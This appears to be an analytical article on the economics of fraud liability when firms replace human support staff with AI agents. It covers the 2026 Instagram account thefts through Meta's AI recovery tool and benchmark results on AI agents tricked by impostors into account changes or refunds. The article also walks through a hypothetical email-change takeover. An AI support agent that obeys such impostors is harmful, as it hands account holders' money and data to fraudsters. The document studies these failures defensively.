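# Who Bears the Fraud Losses When AI Replaces Human Customer Support

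## What customer support can do to an account, and who can lose by it

Much of customer support carries little risk, such as explaining a bill or tracing a parcel. But support can also change the records that determine who controls an account. Depending on the company, a support worker can replace the email address or phone number, reset a password, issue a refund, cancel a bank card and send a new one, or change the bank account that receives a seller's earnings. A fraudster who persuades support to do one of these things on someone else's account can steal from that person without breaking into a computer. If the fraudster gains control of the account, security specialists call this an account takeover.

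Companies are now giving this work to AI support agents, which are AI systems that answer customers and can act on their accounts. The company that uses such an agent (the deploying firm) saves on wages. If the agent lets more impostors through than support workers did, the customers whose accounts are robbed bear part of the added loss, and people who never dealt with the firm bear another part. The question is whether a firm that keeps the savings but pays only some of the losses has enough reason to automate safely and, if not, whether liability, regulation or both would provide it.

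### Support as a gatekeeper of identity

People forget passwords and lose phones, so every login system needs a way to let owners back in when they can't prove ownership in the usual way. Very often, they have to contact support. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (Amft, Krause and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when people lose the second factor of a login, such as the code from a phone app that a site requires in addition to the password. In the help pages of 1,303 websites that offer this protection, the most common documented recovery method was contacting support (491 sites), slightly ahead of backup codes that the user saves in advance (451). Another 321 sites published nothing about recovery. The researchers then opened accounts on 71 of the sites, switched on the second factor, and tried to get back in as if they had lost it. They recovered just over half of the accounts, and in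 most cases they needed only access to the email inbox tied to the account.

The researchers recovered their own accounts, so their result measures how little the sites required, not how often criminals succeed. An account is only as secure as the procedure for recovering it, and on many sites anyone who can read email sent to the address on file can complete that procedure. A routine request to change that address can therefore give someone else control of the account.

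Before changing an account, customer support checks that the person asking is the account holder, often with a few questions. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of AI telephone agents, describes a simulated utility company whose callers must give an account number and a full name, plus either the last four digits of a card, a postal code or the amount of the last bill. Someone with one of the customer's paper bills would normally have enough information to pass.

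### Agents that answer and agents that act

For years, companies did not let software make these decisions. In *When AI Agents Take Actions*, an article for the trade publication CX Today, Willing (2026) describes chatbots that gave scripted answers and never changed an account. Customers who wanted to move money or change their data went to a person, whom Willing calls the "authorization gatekeeper". The newer agents connect directly to the company's systems and can issue refunds, change account details and reset passwords. An agent that only answers questions can misinform a customer, for instance by inventing a refund policy, but one with this access can also change an account at an impostor's request.

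A language model can act on a customer's account only through tools, which are functions in the company's software that the model can call. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fictional bank's telephone line, where an AI agent has five tools. They look up a customer, find a card by its last four digits, change the card's status (freeze, cancel or activate), order a replacement and update the delivery status. The researchers, who work for Veris AI, a company that runs such simulations, graded both what the agent said and what it did, because the two can differ. An agent may say it has frozen a card without calling any tool, or correctly refuse a request after it has already read out the account data.

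Meyer and colleagues ran 3,300 simulated calls across eleven voice systems, with callers who applied pressure or trickery in about a third of the scenarios. The agents were good at refusing to act for callers who had not passed verification. They were worse at withholding information. An agent that turned a caller away would still reveal which detail was wrong, so an impostor could correct it and call again. The simulated utility in *VAmoS Part Deux* has a partial remedy. Its account tools do not run until a separate verification tool has matched the caller's details, three failures block further attempts, and the verification tool never reports which detail failed. A fraudster cannot persuade the model to bypass these controls, because the model cannot override them, but one who has the right details can still get into the account.

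AI agents that can act on customers' accounts already serve the public at very large firms. In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that can reset passwords and update profile settings, on Facebook first (Meta, 2026). Meta's *Customer support* page also lists changing contact information and helping people regain access to an account. Meta then began offering the assistant to people who cannot log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. Their identity is the hardest to check, because they lack a logged-in session, which is at least some evidence that a user knew the password. By June, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), hackers were saying that they had taken over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking the assistant to change the email address.

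### One fraudulent request

Suppose a potter sells her work through an account on a social platform. The account has 8,000 followers and holds several months of earnings and years of private messages. An AI support agent runs the platform's help chat.

The fraudster starts by collecting the potter's name, postal address and phone number, all of which are on her shop page or in an old data leak. He opens the support chat, writes that he has lost access to his email account and asks the agent to put a new email address on file. The agent checks his details against the account, they match, and it makes the change. He asks for a password reset, and the link arrives in his own inbox. He logs in, signs out every other device, replaces the phone number and the payout bank account, and withdraws the earnings. Over the next few hours he reads the messages and announces an advance sale of dinner sets,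 payable by bank transfer. Some followers pay. Meanwhile the potter contacts support and fails verification, because the contact details on file are now the fraudster's.

No single step here looks like an attack. People do lose access to old email accounts, and a support worker who refused every request to change the address would lock out many honest customers. Ali Sarrafi, chief executive of the company Kovant, told Willing that many security problems come from agents "performing the right action, but in the wrong context". Once the address had changed, the platform's ordinary procedures all worked for the wrong person.

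### Who loses, and what

The potter is the customer and the platform is the deploying firm. The firm may also use a vendor, the company that supplies the AI support agent. Fin, formerly Intercom, is one of the larger vendors. Salesforce, which completed its purchase of Fin in September 2026, says Fin has more than 30,000 business customers (Salesforce, 2026), so a weakness in one vendor's product could expose accounts at many firms at once.

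Intercom charges $0.99 per outcome for its AI agent, Fin. It counts an issue as resolved when the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves and asks for nothing more for 24 hours. A fraudster's request would therefore normally count as resolved if the fraudster gets the new address, thanks the agent and leaves. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's O'Reilly said of this kind of pricing that "we now carry a lot of the risk", meaning the risk of losing revenue when the agent performs worse than the company expected. Pricing per outcome does not address the risk of theft from the customers of businesses that use Fin.

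The potter loses her earnings, and she may lose the account where she displays her work. The private data in her messages stays exposed even if the platform restores everything else. She spends days proving who she is, and some followers will blame her for the false sale. People who sent money lose it, though they never dealt with support. The platform may also lose through refunds, staff time and customers who leave, but how much of the potter's loss it must repay depends on the law and its own terms.

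Willing reports a projection of $17 billion in losses from account takeover in 2025, up from $13 billion the year before. That total covers takeovers through customer support as well as other routes, such as malware that steals passwords.

### Three terms from economics

An externality is a cost that a decision puts on someone other than the person or firm making it. For example, a bar that plays loud music until two in the morning keeps the revenue, but its neighbours lose sleep. When a platform loosens its verification step to speed up support, the money that followers lose through stolen accounts is also an externality.

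Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the loss and cannot observe the care taken. A driver who rents a car with full insurance may leave it in a narrow street where he would never park his own, and the insurer will not find out. The term can apply to both firms and customers. A platform that does not pay for account takeovers has less reason to check identities carefully, and its customers cannot see whether it does. A customer who knows the platform will refund every theft has less reason to guard her password.

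The least-cost avoider is the party able to prevent a loss most cheaply. A landlord, for example, can fix a loose stair with a few screws, while tenants and visitors would have to watch their feet for years. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) apply this idea, which they take from the legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed, to AI agents. The idea favours placing liability on the agent's provider, because users may be unable to spot or repair a defect. Gabison and Xian add that providers may resist because they cannot anticipate how others will deploy the product. Both arguments have some force in customer support, where the vendor knows the model but the deploying firm decides which tools the agent gets and what counts as proof of identity. The potter took no part in the conversation and could have done little beyond keeping her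 details private.

The potter already has a contract with the platform, and its terms or its price could in principle cover her loss. The platform could promise to reimburse her for any theft its support let through and charge slightly more, or a rival could win her over with stricter checks. Gabison and Xian, drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, similarly argue that once legislators and courts have settled who holds which rights, AI providers and users can divide the risk by contract. But in practice the potter cannot compare verification steps before she signs up, and she may never read the terms.

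The potter's followers have no part in that bargain. A follower may have an account on the same platform, but the terms he agreed to cover his own account, and nobody asks him what he would pay to protect the potter's better. Her sister, who receives a message begging for an urgent loan, may not use the platform at all. Even a perfectly informed potter who bargained hard would pay for protection only up to what a takeover would cost her and the people she cares about, so the price would not reflect strangers' losses.

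### How far firms have automated support, and what it saves them

Much of the evidence on adoption comes from companies that sell AI support tools. Salesforce, which sells AI support agents, commissioned *State of Service* (2026), a survey of 3,075 service professionals in 13 countries. In the survey, 66% of service organisations reported using agentic AI (software that can take actions), up from 39% a year earlier. When AI took part in resolving a case, it finished the work alone 40% of the time. Most of the AI agents had access to sensitive data, such as payment information or health records.

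ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide* (2026), based on 207 US organisations, gives a lower figure, with 18% of web chats handled without a person, up from 6% in 2020. ContactBabel is an industry research firm that also advises vendors. The two results are compatible because Salesforce counted organisations that had started and ContactBabel counted conversations. Most firms have started, but people still take part in most US web chats.

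Companies are gradually reducing support staff as they adopt AI. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 321 customer service leaders in autumn 2025 and found that 31% had made layoffs because of AI or planned to by early 2027, while 63% were shrinking their frontline staff through attrition. In a separate survey of 199 leaders in April and May 2026, Gartner (2026) found that AI spending had risen by 38% but total support budgets by only 2%, and that leaders were increasingly moving money away from labour.

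The reason is the cost of a single contact. ContactBabel gives figures for human agents and, in *Voice AI in the Contact Centre*, one for AI on the telephone. Fin's figure is a seller's list price, and Gartner (2026) gives a forecast for 2030.

| Contact | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound telephone call, US average | $7.20 | ContactBabel, survey |
| Web chat, US average | about $5.85 | worked out from the same survey |
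| Email, US average | about $4.90 | worked out from the same survey |
| Voice AI self-service call, US | about $0.40 | ContactBabel |
| Issue resolved by the Fin agent | $0.99, on top of a monthly plan | Fin, seller's price |
| Issue resolved by generative AI, 2030 | more than $3 | Gartner, forecast |

Comparing $0.40 with $7.20 overstates the saving, because human agents keep the harder calls and some automated contacts still end with a person. ContactBabel reports that 21% of web self-service sessions lead to a phone call. If the same share of voice AI calls did, each would cost about $1.90 on average. The firm would still save more than $5 a call, or over $5 million on a million calls a year, before the cost of building and supervising the AI agent. Salesforce claims an average resolution rate of 76% for Fin, which would leave a similar share for people to handle. Gartner expects the saving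 to shrink as vendors stop subsidising prices and take on more complex work, and expects AI to cost more per resolved issue than many offshore support workers by 2030.

ContactBabel estimates that US contact centres spend $12.3 billion a year checking callers' security details by hand. An AI support agent takes over that check along with the rest of the call, so part of what a firm saves on wages is money it used to spend on keeping impostors out.

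## The Instagram account thefts of 2026 and who paid for them

For about six weeks in April and May 2026, a check of this kind failed on Instagram, and strangers could get password reset links for other people's accounts through Meta's AI support tool. Meta later reported that they may have entered up to 20,225 accounts. Meta had both built and deployed the tool, so it had no supplier to share the blame.

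### From launch to shutdown

In December 2025 Meta conceded, in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), that its support had not always met expectations. As a remedy, it began testing an AI assistant on Facebook that could help people recover accounts. Meta launched the assistant widely on 19 March 2026 and promised to reply to most requests in under five seconds. In the same announcement, it said another of its AI systems had stopped an account takeover by connecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Meta said a person reviewing the account would have thought each of these harmless.

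The thefts began on 17 April, according to the report Meta later filed in Maine (Office of the Maine Attorney General, *Data Breach Notices*, 2026). The flaw may be older, since Telegram messages seen by reporters at the news site 404 Media suggest that it had existed for several months (Tangermann, *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, 2026).

Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, 44 days after the date in the Maine report. Instructions for the thefts were spreading through Telegram channels that day, according to the journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security (2026). Meta did not explain in its letters to the states how it found out, but the timing suggests that it learned of the thefts from the publicity and that its own monitoring had missed them.

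Krebs published his report on 1 June, the same day as 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. The stolen accounts included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Pro-Iranian images and messages briefly appeared on the Obama White House and Space Force accounts. Meta confirmed that the Obama White House account was hacked but disputed that the hackers got in through the support tool, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

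Reports conflict on when the thefts stopped. A Meta spokesperson, Andy Stone, said on Monday 1 June that the company had fixed the problem. On Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to TechCrunch reporting summarised by The Next Web. But in its *Incident Notification* (2026) to the attorney general of Nebraska, Meta wrote that it had disabled the tool and cancelled all outstanding reset links on the day it identified the abuse. Both versions can be true if Tuesday's reports came from owners who were late to notice an earlier theft. Meta had also put a security check on the affected accounts, which would have kept owners out until they proved who they were. The Telegram members were advertising stolen usernames, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

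On 5 June, Meta sent the Nebraska letter and notified other states, including Maine. The Maine report gives 19 June as the date for notifying users, nine weeks after the thefts began. Some victims heard sooner. Whittaker (2026) reported in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that Instagram had started sending password reset notices in the first days of June. Meta promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery procedures on its other platforms.

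### How many accounts, and where

In its report to Maine, Meta listed 20,225 people affected in total, 30 of them living in Maine. The form has no field for whether the total is American or worldwide. *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026), published by ClaimDepot, a site for people seeking compensation, places all of them in the United States, but neither Meta's report to Maine nor its letter to Nebraska supports that.

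The state figures, however, suggest that about two thirds of the 20,225 victims lived outside the United States. Meta reported 37 affected users in Nebraska, which brings the total for Nebraska and Maine to 67. The two states have about 3.4 million people, or 1% of the American population. If American victims were spread evenly across the population, 67 in these two states would mean about 6,700 nationwide.

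That estimate is rough, partly because thieves wanted valuable usernames, whose owners may live disproportionately in places like California and New York. Meta had first offered the login help in the United States and Canada, and planned to expand it to more countries soon. The total probably covers accounts worldwide, but only Meta can confirm that.

Sources also differ on whether the figure is a minimum or a maximum. Whittaker wrote that Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people, but Meta told Nebraska that its count for the state was an upper bound. That count included users who had no second login factor, whose password someone had reset through the tool, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Some of those logins may have been the owners' own. If the thefts did start before 17 April, earlier victims may be missing from the total. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI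 to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a much higher number. The difference might be accounts whose password changed but which the thieves could not enter. Meta has not confirmed that, and its filing is the better source.

Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its 'AI' Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) puts Instagram at roughly 3 billion active accounts, so the thefts affected about one in 150,000. Few users will leave over a risk that small, so Meta probably lost little business.

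Meta could also argue that AI has made accounts safer overall. In December 2025 it claimed that new account hacks on Facebook and Instagram had fallen by more than 30% in a year, and it credited AI security systems. It gave no starting number, so the gain is hard to compare with the 2026 thefts. A 30% fall from a million hacked accounts would have spared 300,000 people, far more than the thefts affected, but a 30% fall from 50,000 would have spared only 15,000, and the thefts may have wiped out that gain. In either case, Meta credited the systems that block suspicious logins, and it could have kept those without letting a support tool send reset links to people who were locked out.

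### Accounts with two-factor authentication

Early reports conflicted on whether two-factor authentication protected an account. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* and Quartz (2026) reported that the hackers had bypassed it, and Tangermann wrote that the method let them complete the two-factor check. Krebs reported the opposite, and the hackers who released a video had said that the method failed on every account with a second factor. Meta also wrote in its letter of 5 June that a thief who had reset the password could log in only if the owner had not switched on two-factor authentication.

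Krebs's version is almost certainly right. Meta had an interest in understating the damage, but the hackers were showing off and had no reason to admit a weakness in their method. The confusion may have come from the one-time codes that Instagram sends during password recovery, which look like second-factor codes. A thief could perhaps still change the password on an account protected by a second factor, but could not get in. A support tool that could also remove the second factor would have left these accounts open too.

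So the victims could have protected themselves for free, and Meta's notices now recommend that they do so. Because full refunds create moral hazard, that is a reason to leave some of the loss with them. But they could not see that the email check was broken, and they could reasonably expect a password reset link to go to the address on file. Meta was clearly the least-cost avoider, because it could have prevented all the thefts by comparing two email addresses, while more than 20,000 people would have had to guard separately against a fault they did not know about.

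### Was the AI at fault?

Meta says the AI was not to blame. It wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug in a separate code path caused the system to send the reset link to the email address a person supplied without checking that it matched the one on the account. If this is accurate, an ordinary web form with the same bug would have let the thieves in just as easily.

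Several critics blamed the decision to use AI at all. 404 Media described the "extreme risk" of handing support and other critical functions to a chatbot. The Next Web argued that Meta had let its assistant act without the identity checks that support workers routinely apply. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs that AI agents are as eager to help as human staff and as easy to trick, and that he expects many more such attacks.

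Goldin's warning fits this system poorly, though it may well hold for others. Persuasion matters when the model decides whether to believe someone. According to Meta, ordinary code was supposed to make that decision here, but the code skipped it. The simulated utility in *VAmoS Part Deux* also leaves the decision to ordinary code. That design is sound, but it depends entirely on the code's check.

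The Next Web makes a better argument, but it assumes that support workers would have done the job properly, when people also let impostors through. Krebs quotes a security blog that called Instagram's human support "notoriously poor" and described recoveries that took weeks. Honest users who had lost their accounts stood to gain from a tool that answered in seconds, so the benefits of automation did not all go to Meta.

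Meta's explanation also has weaknesses. A company lawyer wrote it for regulators, and nobody outside Meta has published an examination of the code. Early reports described the assistant as changing the address on an account, while Meta's letter mentions only reset links sent to addresses not on file. If the assistant could do both, it had more power than Meta described in the letter.

Even if Meta is right about the bug, the bug does not explain why attackers could take over so many accounts before anyone stopped them. They took 20,225 accounts in 44 days, an average of about 460 a day. By Meta's own description, no reset links should have gone to addresses not on file. A daily count of such links would have exposed the fault on the first day. A test in which an employee asked for a link to the wrong address would have exposed it before launch. Meta appears to have either done neither or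 ignored the results. Techdirt attributed this to a rush to market. Whittaker noted that the thefts came soon after Meta had laid off thousands of employees, but there is no evidence that the layoffs contributed.

A conventional software fault seems to have let the thieves in, and Meta's choices about testing and monitoring seem to have let them continue. Those choices mattered more because Meta had given an automated system the power to reset passwords, and it could repeat the same mistake hundreds of times a day without a person seeing the requests. Meta is responsible whether the cause was a software fault or a manipulated model. The distinction matters mainly for prevention, because a firm that tested only whether its model could be manipulated would have missed this fault.

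### Who lost what

The account holders lost control of their accounts for periods that Meta has not published. The thieves could see contact details, dates of birth, private messages and connected services. Meta wrote that it was "unaware" of what personal information, if any, they had accessed. On the Maine form, it answered "No" when asked whether it had offered identity theft protection, which American companies often buy for breach victims. Users told 404 Media that they could not reach a person for help, and CyberInsider reported similar complaints about automated support.

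The thefts also harmed people whose accounts were not stolen. Thieves may have read private messages that other people had exchanged with victims. Followers saw a thief's posts under a name they trusted, and some may have sent money, as the potter's followers did, though there are no public reports of how many did or how much they sent. Public offices bear some of the burden too. Attorneys general from 41 states had earlier complained to Meta that its users' requests for help with stolen accounts were draining their resources.

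Meta had to pay for repairs, legal work, and notices to users and states, and it lost the use of its recovery tool while it was off. It has not published a figure for any of these losses. Android Authority reported that Meta paused only the recovery tool and continued its wider plans for AI.

The thieves' gain came from short usernames, which collectors buy because they are scarce. Krebs reported that the hackers claimed to have taken names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. The Decoder reported that a single sought-after name could fetch as much as six figures and that some changed hands within minutes. These figures are asking prices and the hackers' own claims, and nobody has published a record of sales. Meta secured the stolen accounts, so some buyers may have paid for names they could not keep. If a buyer did keep a name, the price is part of what its owner lost,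 so adding the thieves' gain to the victims' losses would count the same money twice.

| Party | Loss or gain | Amount on record | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holders | Control of the account, private data, time, sometimes a valuable username | Up to 20,225 accounts, with no sum in money | Days locked out, lost income, later misuse of the data |
| Outsiders | Exposure of messages they had exchanged with victims, false posts, public offices' time | None | How many people, and any money they lost |
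| Meta | Repairs, legal work, notices, a tool out of service | None published | The total cost, and what the tool had saved |
| Fraudsters | Gain from reselling usernames | Over $500,000, claimed by the hackers (Krebs on Security) | Actual sales, and the value of any stolen data |

Because of the gaps in the table, nobody can work out what fraction of the total loss Meta paid. Its known costs were those of any company cleaning up after a breach, and none of them went to victims as compensation.

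A court could still change that. In June the site ClassActionU was inviting affected users to join a possible class action, in which many people sue together. But as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public record of a lawsuit, regulator's inquiry, fine, settlement or compensation scheme over these thefts, although a small claim or a confidential inquiry could easily go unnoticed.

An older case suggests how Meta might defend itself. Users who had lost hacked Facebook accounts brought a class action accusing the company of failing to help them. In April, according to MLex's *Meta moves to dismiss third amended complaint in class action* (2026), Meta asked a federal judge to dismiss the third amended complaint, arguing that its terms do not guarantee access to an account. If that argument succeeds, it could also weaken at least the contract claims of Instagram users who lost their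 accounts through Meta's own tool.

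## How replacing people with AI changes the risk of fraud

Meta's tool let in as many as 460 impostors a day, but support workers let impostors in too. Whether automation raises the risk of fraud depends on how often workers do this and what kind of mistakes they make.

### How support workers fail

The best measurement comes from mobile phone carriers. A phone number is tied to a SIM card, and a customer with a new card can ask the carrier to move the number to it. In SIM swap fraud, an impostor makes this request and then receives the victim's calls and texts, including the login codes that many websites send by text. For *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (2020), Lee, Kaiser and colleagues opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten at each of five US carriers. Between May and July 2019, their research assistants phoned customer service and asked for a swap, playing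 an impostor who knew only the customer's name and phone number. The assistants followed a script, and when they could not answer a question, they said they had forgotten or gave a wrong answer.

The callers got the number moved in 39 of the 50 calls. They succeeded every time at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, in six of ten calls at Tracfone and in three of ten at US Mobile.

Workers at the three large carriers mostly followed the procedure, but the procedure was weak. It accepted details of recent calls or payments that an outsider could find out or even bring about, and a caller who had failed every earlier question needed to pass only one. Tracfone and US Mobile asked nothing that the impostor could answer. The nine swaps there succeeded because workers skipped the check and the carriers' systems still let them change the account. So 30 of the 39 successful swaps came from flawed procedures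 that every worker at a carrier shared, and people who follow a common script repeat its mistakes much as software does.

The researchers regard their result as a lower bound, since a real fraudster could know more and push harder. But they tested mostly prepaid accounts, and their three calls about postpaid accounts suggested that checks there were stricter. T-Mobile also said in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers. When the researchers phoned all five carriers to ask for extra protection on prepaid accounts, none offered any, so prepaid customers could do little to protect themselves.

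Carriers that saved time on checks also exposed other companies' customers to fraud. Lee and colleagues examined 145 websites that used phone-based codes and found 17 where a stolen number alone was enough to take over an account. Nine of the 17 had still not fixed the problem after the researchers warned them.

In July 2025 Clorox sued Cognizant, the IT company that ran its help desk, over a 2023 hack that Clorox blames on weak help desk security and says cost it $380 million. According to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the complaint includes partial call transcripts in which workers reset passwords without asking for an employee number or a manager's name. Clorox attributes about $50 million of the loss to the clean-up and the rest to products it could not ship. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help desk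 services, which it performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed the claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit go ahead, according to Atkins's *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (2026). The ruling did not settle whether Clorox's account is true.

Clorox was protecting its own business and had a contract with the company that answered the phone, but if its allegations are right, the check still wasn't done.

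Criminals paid overseas support workers for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to copy customer records, so that the criminals could pose as Coinbase and talk those customers into sending money. The breach affected 69,461 customers, according to the company's filing in Maine (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). The workers could see names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances, but they could not move funds.

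In a filing to US securities regulators, Coinbase (2025) estimated that the incident would cost $180 million to $400 million. It later reported $307 million of expenses in its *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), including refunds and legal costs. That is about $4,400 for each customer whose data the workers copied, although many of those customers presumably lost no money.

Coinbase promised in *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) to refund retail customers who had sent money to the criminals as a direct result of the breach, after reviewing the facts. The promise was voluntary and covered only payments made before the announcement on 15 May 2025, so it excluded customers deceived later with the same stolen data. Even so, Coinbase offered its customers more than Meta, which has announced no compensation for the Instagram victims.

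### What changes when software answers

Automated calls can make it profitable for fraudsters to exploit weaknesses too rare to be worth a person's time. Suppose a fraudster spends fifteen minutes on each call, values his time at $20 an hour and expects to make $500 from each account he enters. Each attempt costs him $5, so at least one in 100 must succeed for him to break even. If software makes the call for $0.40, which is what ContactBabel says an automated call costs a company, he needs only one success in 1,250.

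Fraudsters can also use AI against human support workers, so part of the change in risk would come even if no firm replaced its staff. But a staffed line slows them down, because a hundred simultaneous calls would have to wait in a queue and a supervisor would notice. An AI support agent can answer all hundred at once. It also works nights and weekends, when fewer security staff are on duty. A help desk open 40 hours a week is closed more than three quarters of the time, though many large call centres already run day and night.

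Automation also gives the firm a complete, searchable log of every conversation and every change that followed, which it rarely had before. Call centres record calls too, as the Clorox transcripts show, but somebody has to listen to them. A firm can search an AI support agent's log by machine and get an answer the same day.

Logs are useful only if someone looks for the right thing in them. Months before the ransom demand, Coinbase's monitoring had caught individual workers looking at records without a business reason, and the company had fired them and warned the affected customers. But it recognised that these incidents were part of a single campaign only after the criminals wrote to it on 11 May.

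### The same average loss in two patterns

Suppose a firm faces 10,000 fraudulent requests a year, spread evenly, and loses $500 of its customers' money whenever one succeeds. Its support workers mistakenly let an impostor through 2% of the time, which makes about 200 thefts and $100,000 in losses a year. Because the workers' mistakes are independent, the total varies little from year to year, falling between about 170 and 230 thefts in 19 years out of 20.

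Now the firm installs an AI support agent with a check that stops every impostor unless it has a flaw. Each year there is a 2% chance of a flaw, in which case every fraudulent request succeeds until the year ends. The average loss is still $100,000 a year.

| | Support workers, scattered errors | AI support agent, one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts in a typical year | about 200 | 0 |
| Thefts in the worst year of 50 | about 230 | 10,000 |
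| Customers' loss in that year | about $115,000 | $5 million |
| Average loss per year | $100,000 | $100,000 |

A small firm that can pay $100,000 every year out of revenue may not be able to pay $5 million at once. If it goes bankrupt, its customers bear the remaining losses, even if it had promised to cover them. Insurers also worry about the rare year with very large losses, particularly when many firms use the same vendor's agent and a flaw in it affects them all at once.

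Managers can also learn from the steady loss, because they see thefts every month and can tell whether new training helps. With the shared flaw, the firm has an 82% chance of going ten years without a theft, and it could easily conclude that its check is sound when it has only been lucky.

The example so far assumes that fraudsters try at the same rate whether or not there is a flaw, and that the flaw lasts all year. In practice, word of a working method spreads, as it did on Telegram in the Instagram case, and firms eventually notice. Let k be the factor by which attempts rise once fraudsters learn of the flaw, and t the fraction of a year that the flaw lasts. The average yearly loss with the AI support agent is then $100,000 × k × t, which is more than the average loss with support workers whenever k × t is more than 1.

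If attempts rise tenfold, the break-even point is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. A flaw that lasted 44 days, as Meta's did by its own dates, would bring the average to about $120,000, slightly more than with the workers. If the firm closed the flaw after one day, the average would be about $2,700. The same agent can therefore be much safer than people or somewhat more dangerous, depending on how fast the firm notices. The total number of requests is a poor signal of fraud. If the firm handles a million requests a year, even ten times the usual number of fraudulent ones adds only 9% to the daily total, so somebody has to count the suspicious changes separately.

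### What tests of AI support agents have measured

Real AI support agents also make errors inconsistently, because a language model may refuse a request in one conversation and grant the same request in the next. Researchers are measuring how often agents make these errors, mostly by having one model play the fraudster and another the agent.

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four AI models as agents at a simulated bank with 125 fictional customers, 698 internal policy documents and 17 tools for actions such as changing contact details or transferring money. Pai and Xian wrote 107 fraud scenarios by hand, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano played the caller in each. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, handling 64.5% of the scenarios safely, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b did worst, at 49.5%.

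The four models did better on the nine account takeover scenarios than on most others, stopping 24 of 36 attempts. Individual models stopped between three and eight of the nine. All four did badly at spotting people who move stolen money through their own accounts, stopping five of 36 attempts. They also struggled when an ordinary-looking request followed an earlier warning sign, such as a failed guess at a security detail. In those cases, the agent had to remember why it should no longer trust the caller.

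These scores came from a favourable setting in which the search tool returned the policy documents that applied. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the documents itself, as deployed agents do, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%.

These figures are rough. Pai and Xian, who work for the software company LeanMCP, ran each scenario once, and the model that played the caller also graded the results from the transcript, so it could mark a conversation safe even if the agent had made an unsafe change. An agent could also fail by giving the wrong reason when it passed the case to a person, so not every failure was a theft. The four models tested do not include the strongest ones of late 2026.

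Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*, tested voice agents built on seven models in a bank, an IT help desk and a delivery company. A GPT-4o attacker held 250 conversations with each model, adapting its approach as it went. When the agents could read customer records directly, the attacker got past the identity check in 9.2% to 18.0% of attempts. When the agents could only send queries to the database and see the results, the rate fell to zero for all seven models.

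Even with the restricted access, other kinds of attack still gave attackers powers they should not have had, such as a higher credit limit, in 3.2% to 14.8% of attempts. Li and colleagues also found that human attackers beat the identity check more often than the automated attacker did, so the rates measured with the automated attacker may be too low. The models tested are now old, and the paper does not fully describe its sample. An even split of 250 conversations over five kinds of attack would give 50 each, and 50 attempts cannot yield a rate of 9.2%.

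Refunds seem to be harder for agents than other requests. In the customer service tests of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), financial fraud was the only one of six categories in which agents carried out a plainly stated malicious request. Attacks optimised against GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 succeeded 95.0% of the time on each model. The likely reason is that an agent issues refunds the same way to honest and dishonest customers, so it can tell them apart only by checking the facts against the policy. False refund claims take money from the firm, which gives it a direct reason to fix this weakness, whereas account takeovers take money mostly from customers.

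Instructions alone are weak protection against fraud. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, a 2025 paper on simulated airline and retail agents, the retail agents had a simple rule to authenticate users before doing anything sensitive, but they often broke it under attack. Meyer and colleagues' simulated bank agents were better at refusing unverified callers, so performance varies with the model, the design and the attacker.

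Renascence's *AI Customer Service Agents Vulnerable to MFA Bypass, OTP Theft* (2026) repeats September 2026 reports from two security news sites that AI support agents could be manipulated into giving away one-time login codes. It names no researchers and gives no sample or success rate, so it adds little to the tests above.

| Test | Who answered | Attempts | Share that got past the agent or worker |
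|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2019 calls | Support workers at five real carriers | 50 | 78% |
| Li and colleagues, direct access to records | AI voice agents on seven models | 250 per model, all attack types | 9.2% to 18.0% for identity checks |
| Li and colleagues, queries only | The same agents | 250 per model, all attack types | 0% for identity checks |
| Pai and Xian, all scenarios | AI banking agents on four models | 107 per model | 35.5% to 50.5% |
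| Pai and Xian, account takeover | The same agents | 9 per model | 11% to 67% |

The table should not be read as a ranking, because the carriers were real companies with weak procedures, while the AI agents worked for invented companies whose procedures the researchers had written. A fair comparison would give support workers and an AI support agent the same requests under the same policy, and nobody appears to have published one. The figures do rule out the assumption that people set a high standard which AI then lowers.

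The rates per attempt also understate the risk when fraudsters can keep retrying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, a fraudster who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting failed attempts therefore matters at least as much as improving the model.

### What genuine customers gain

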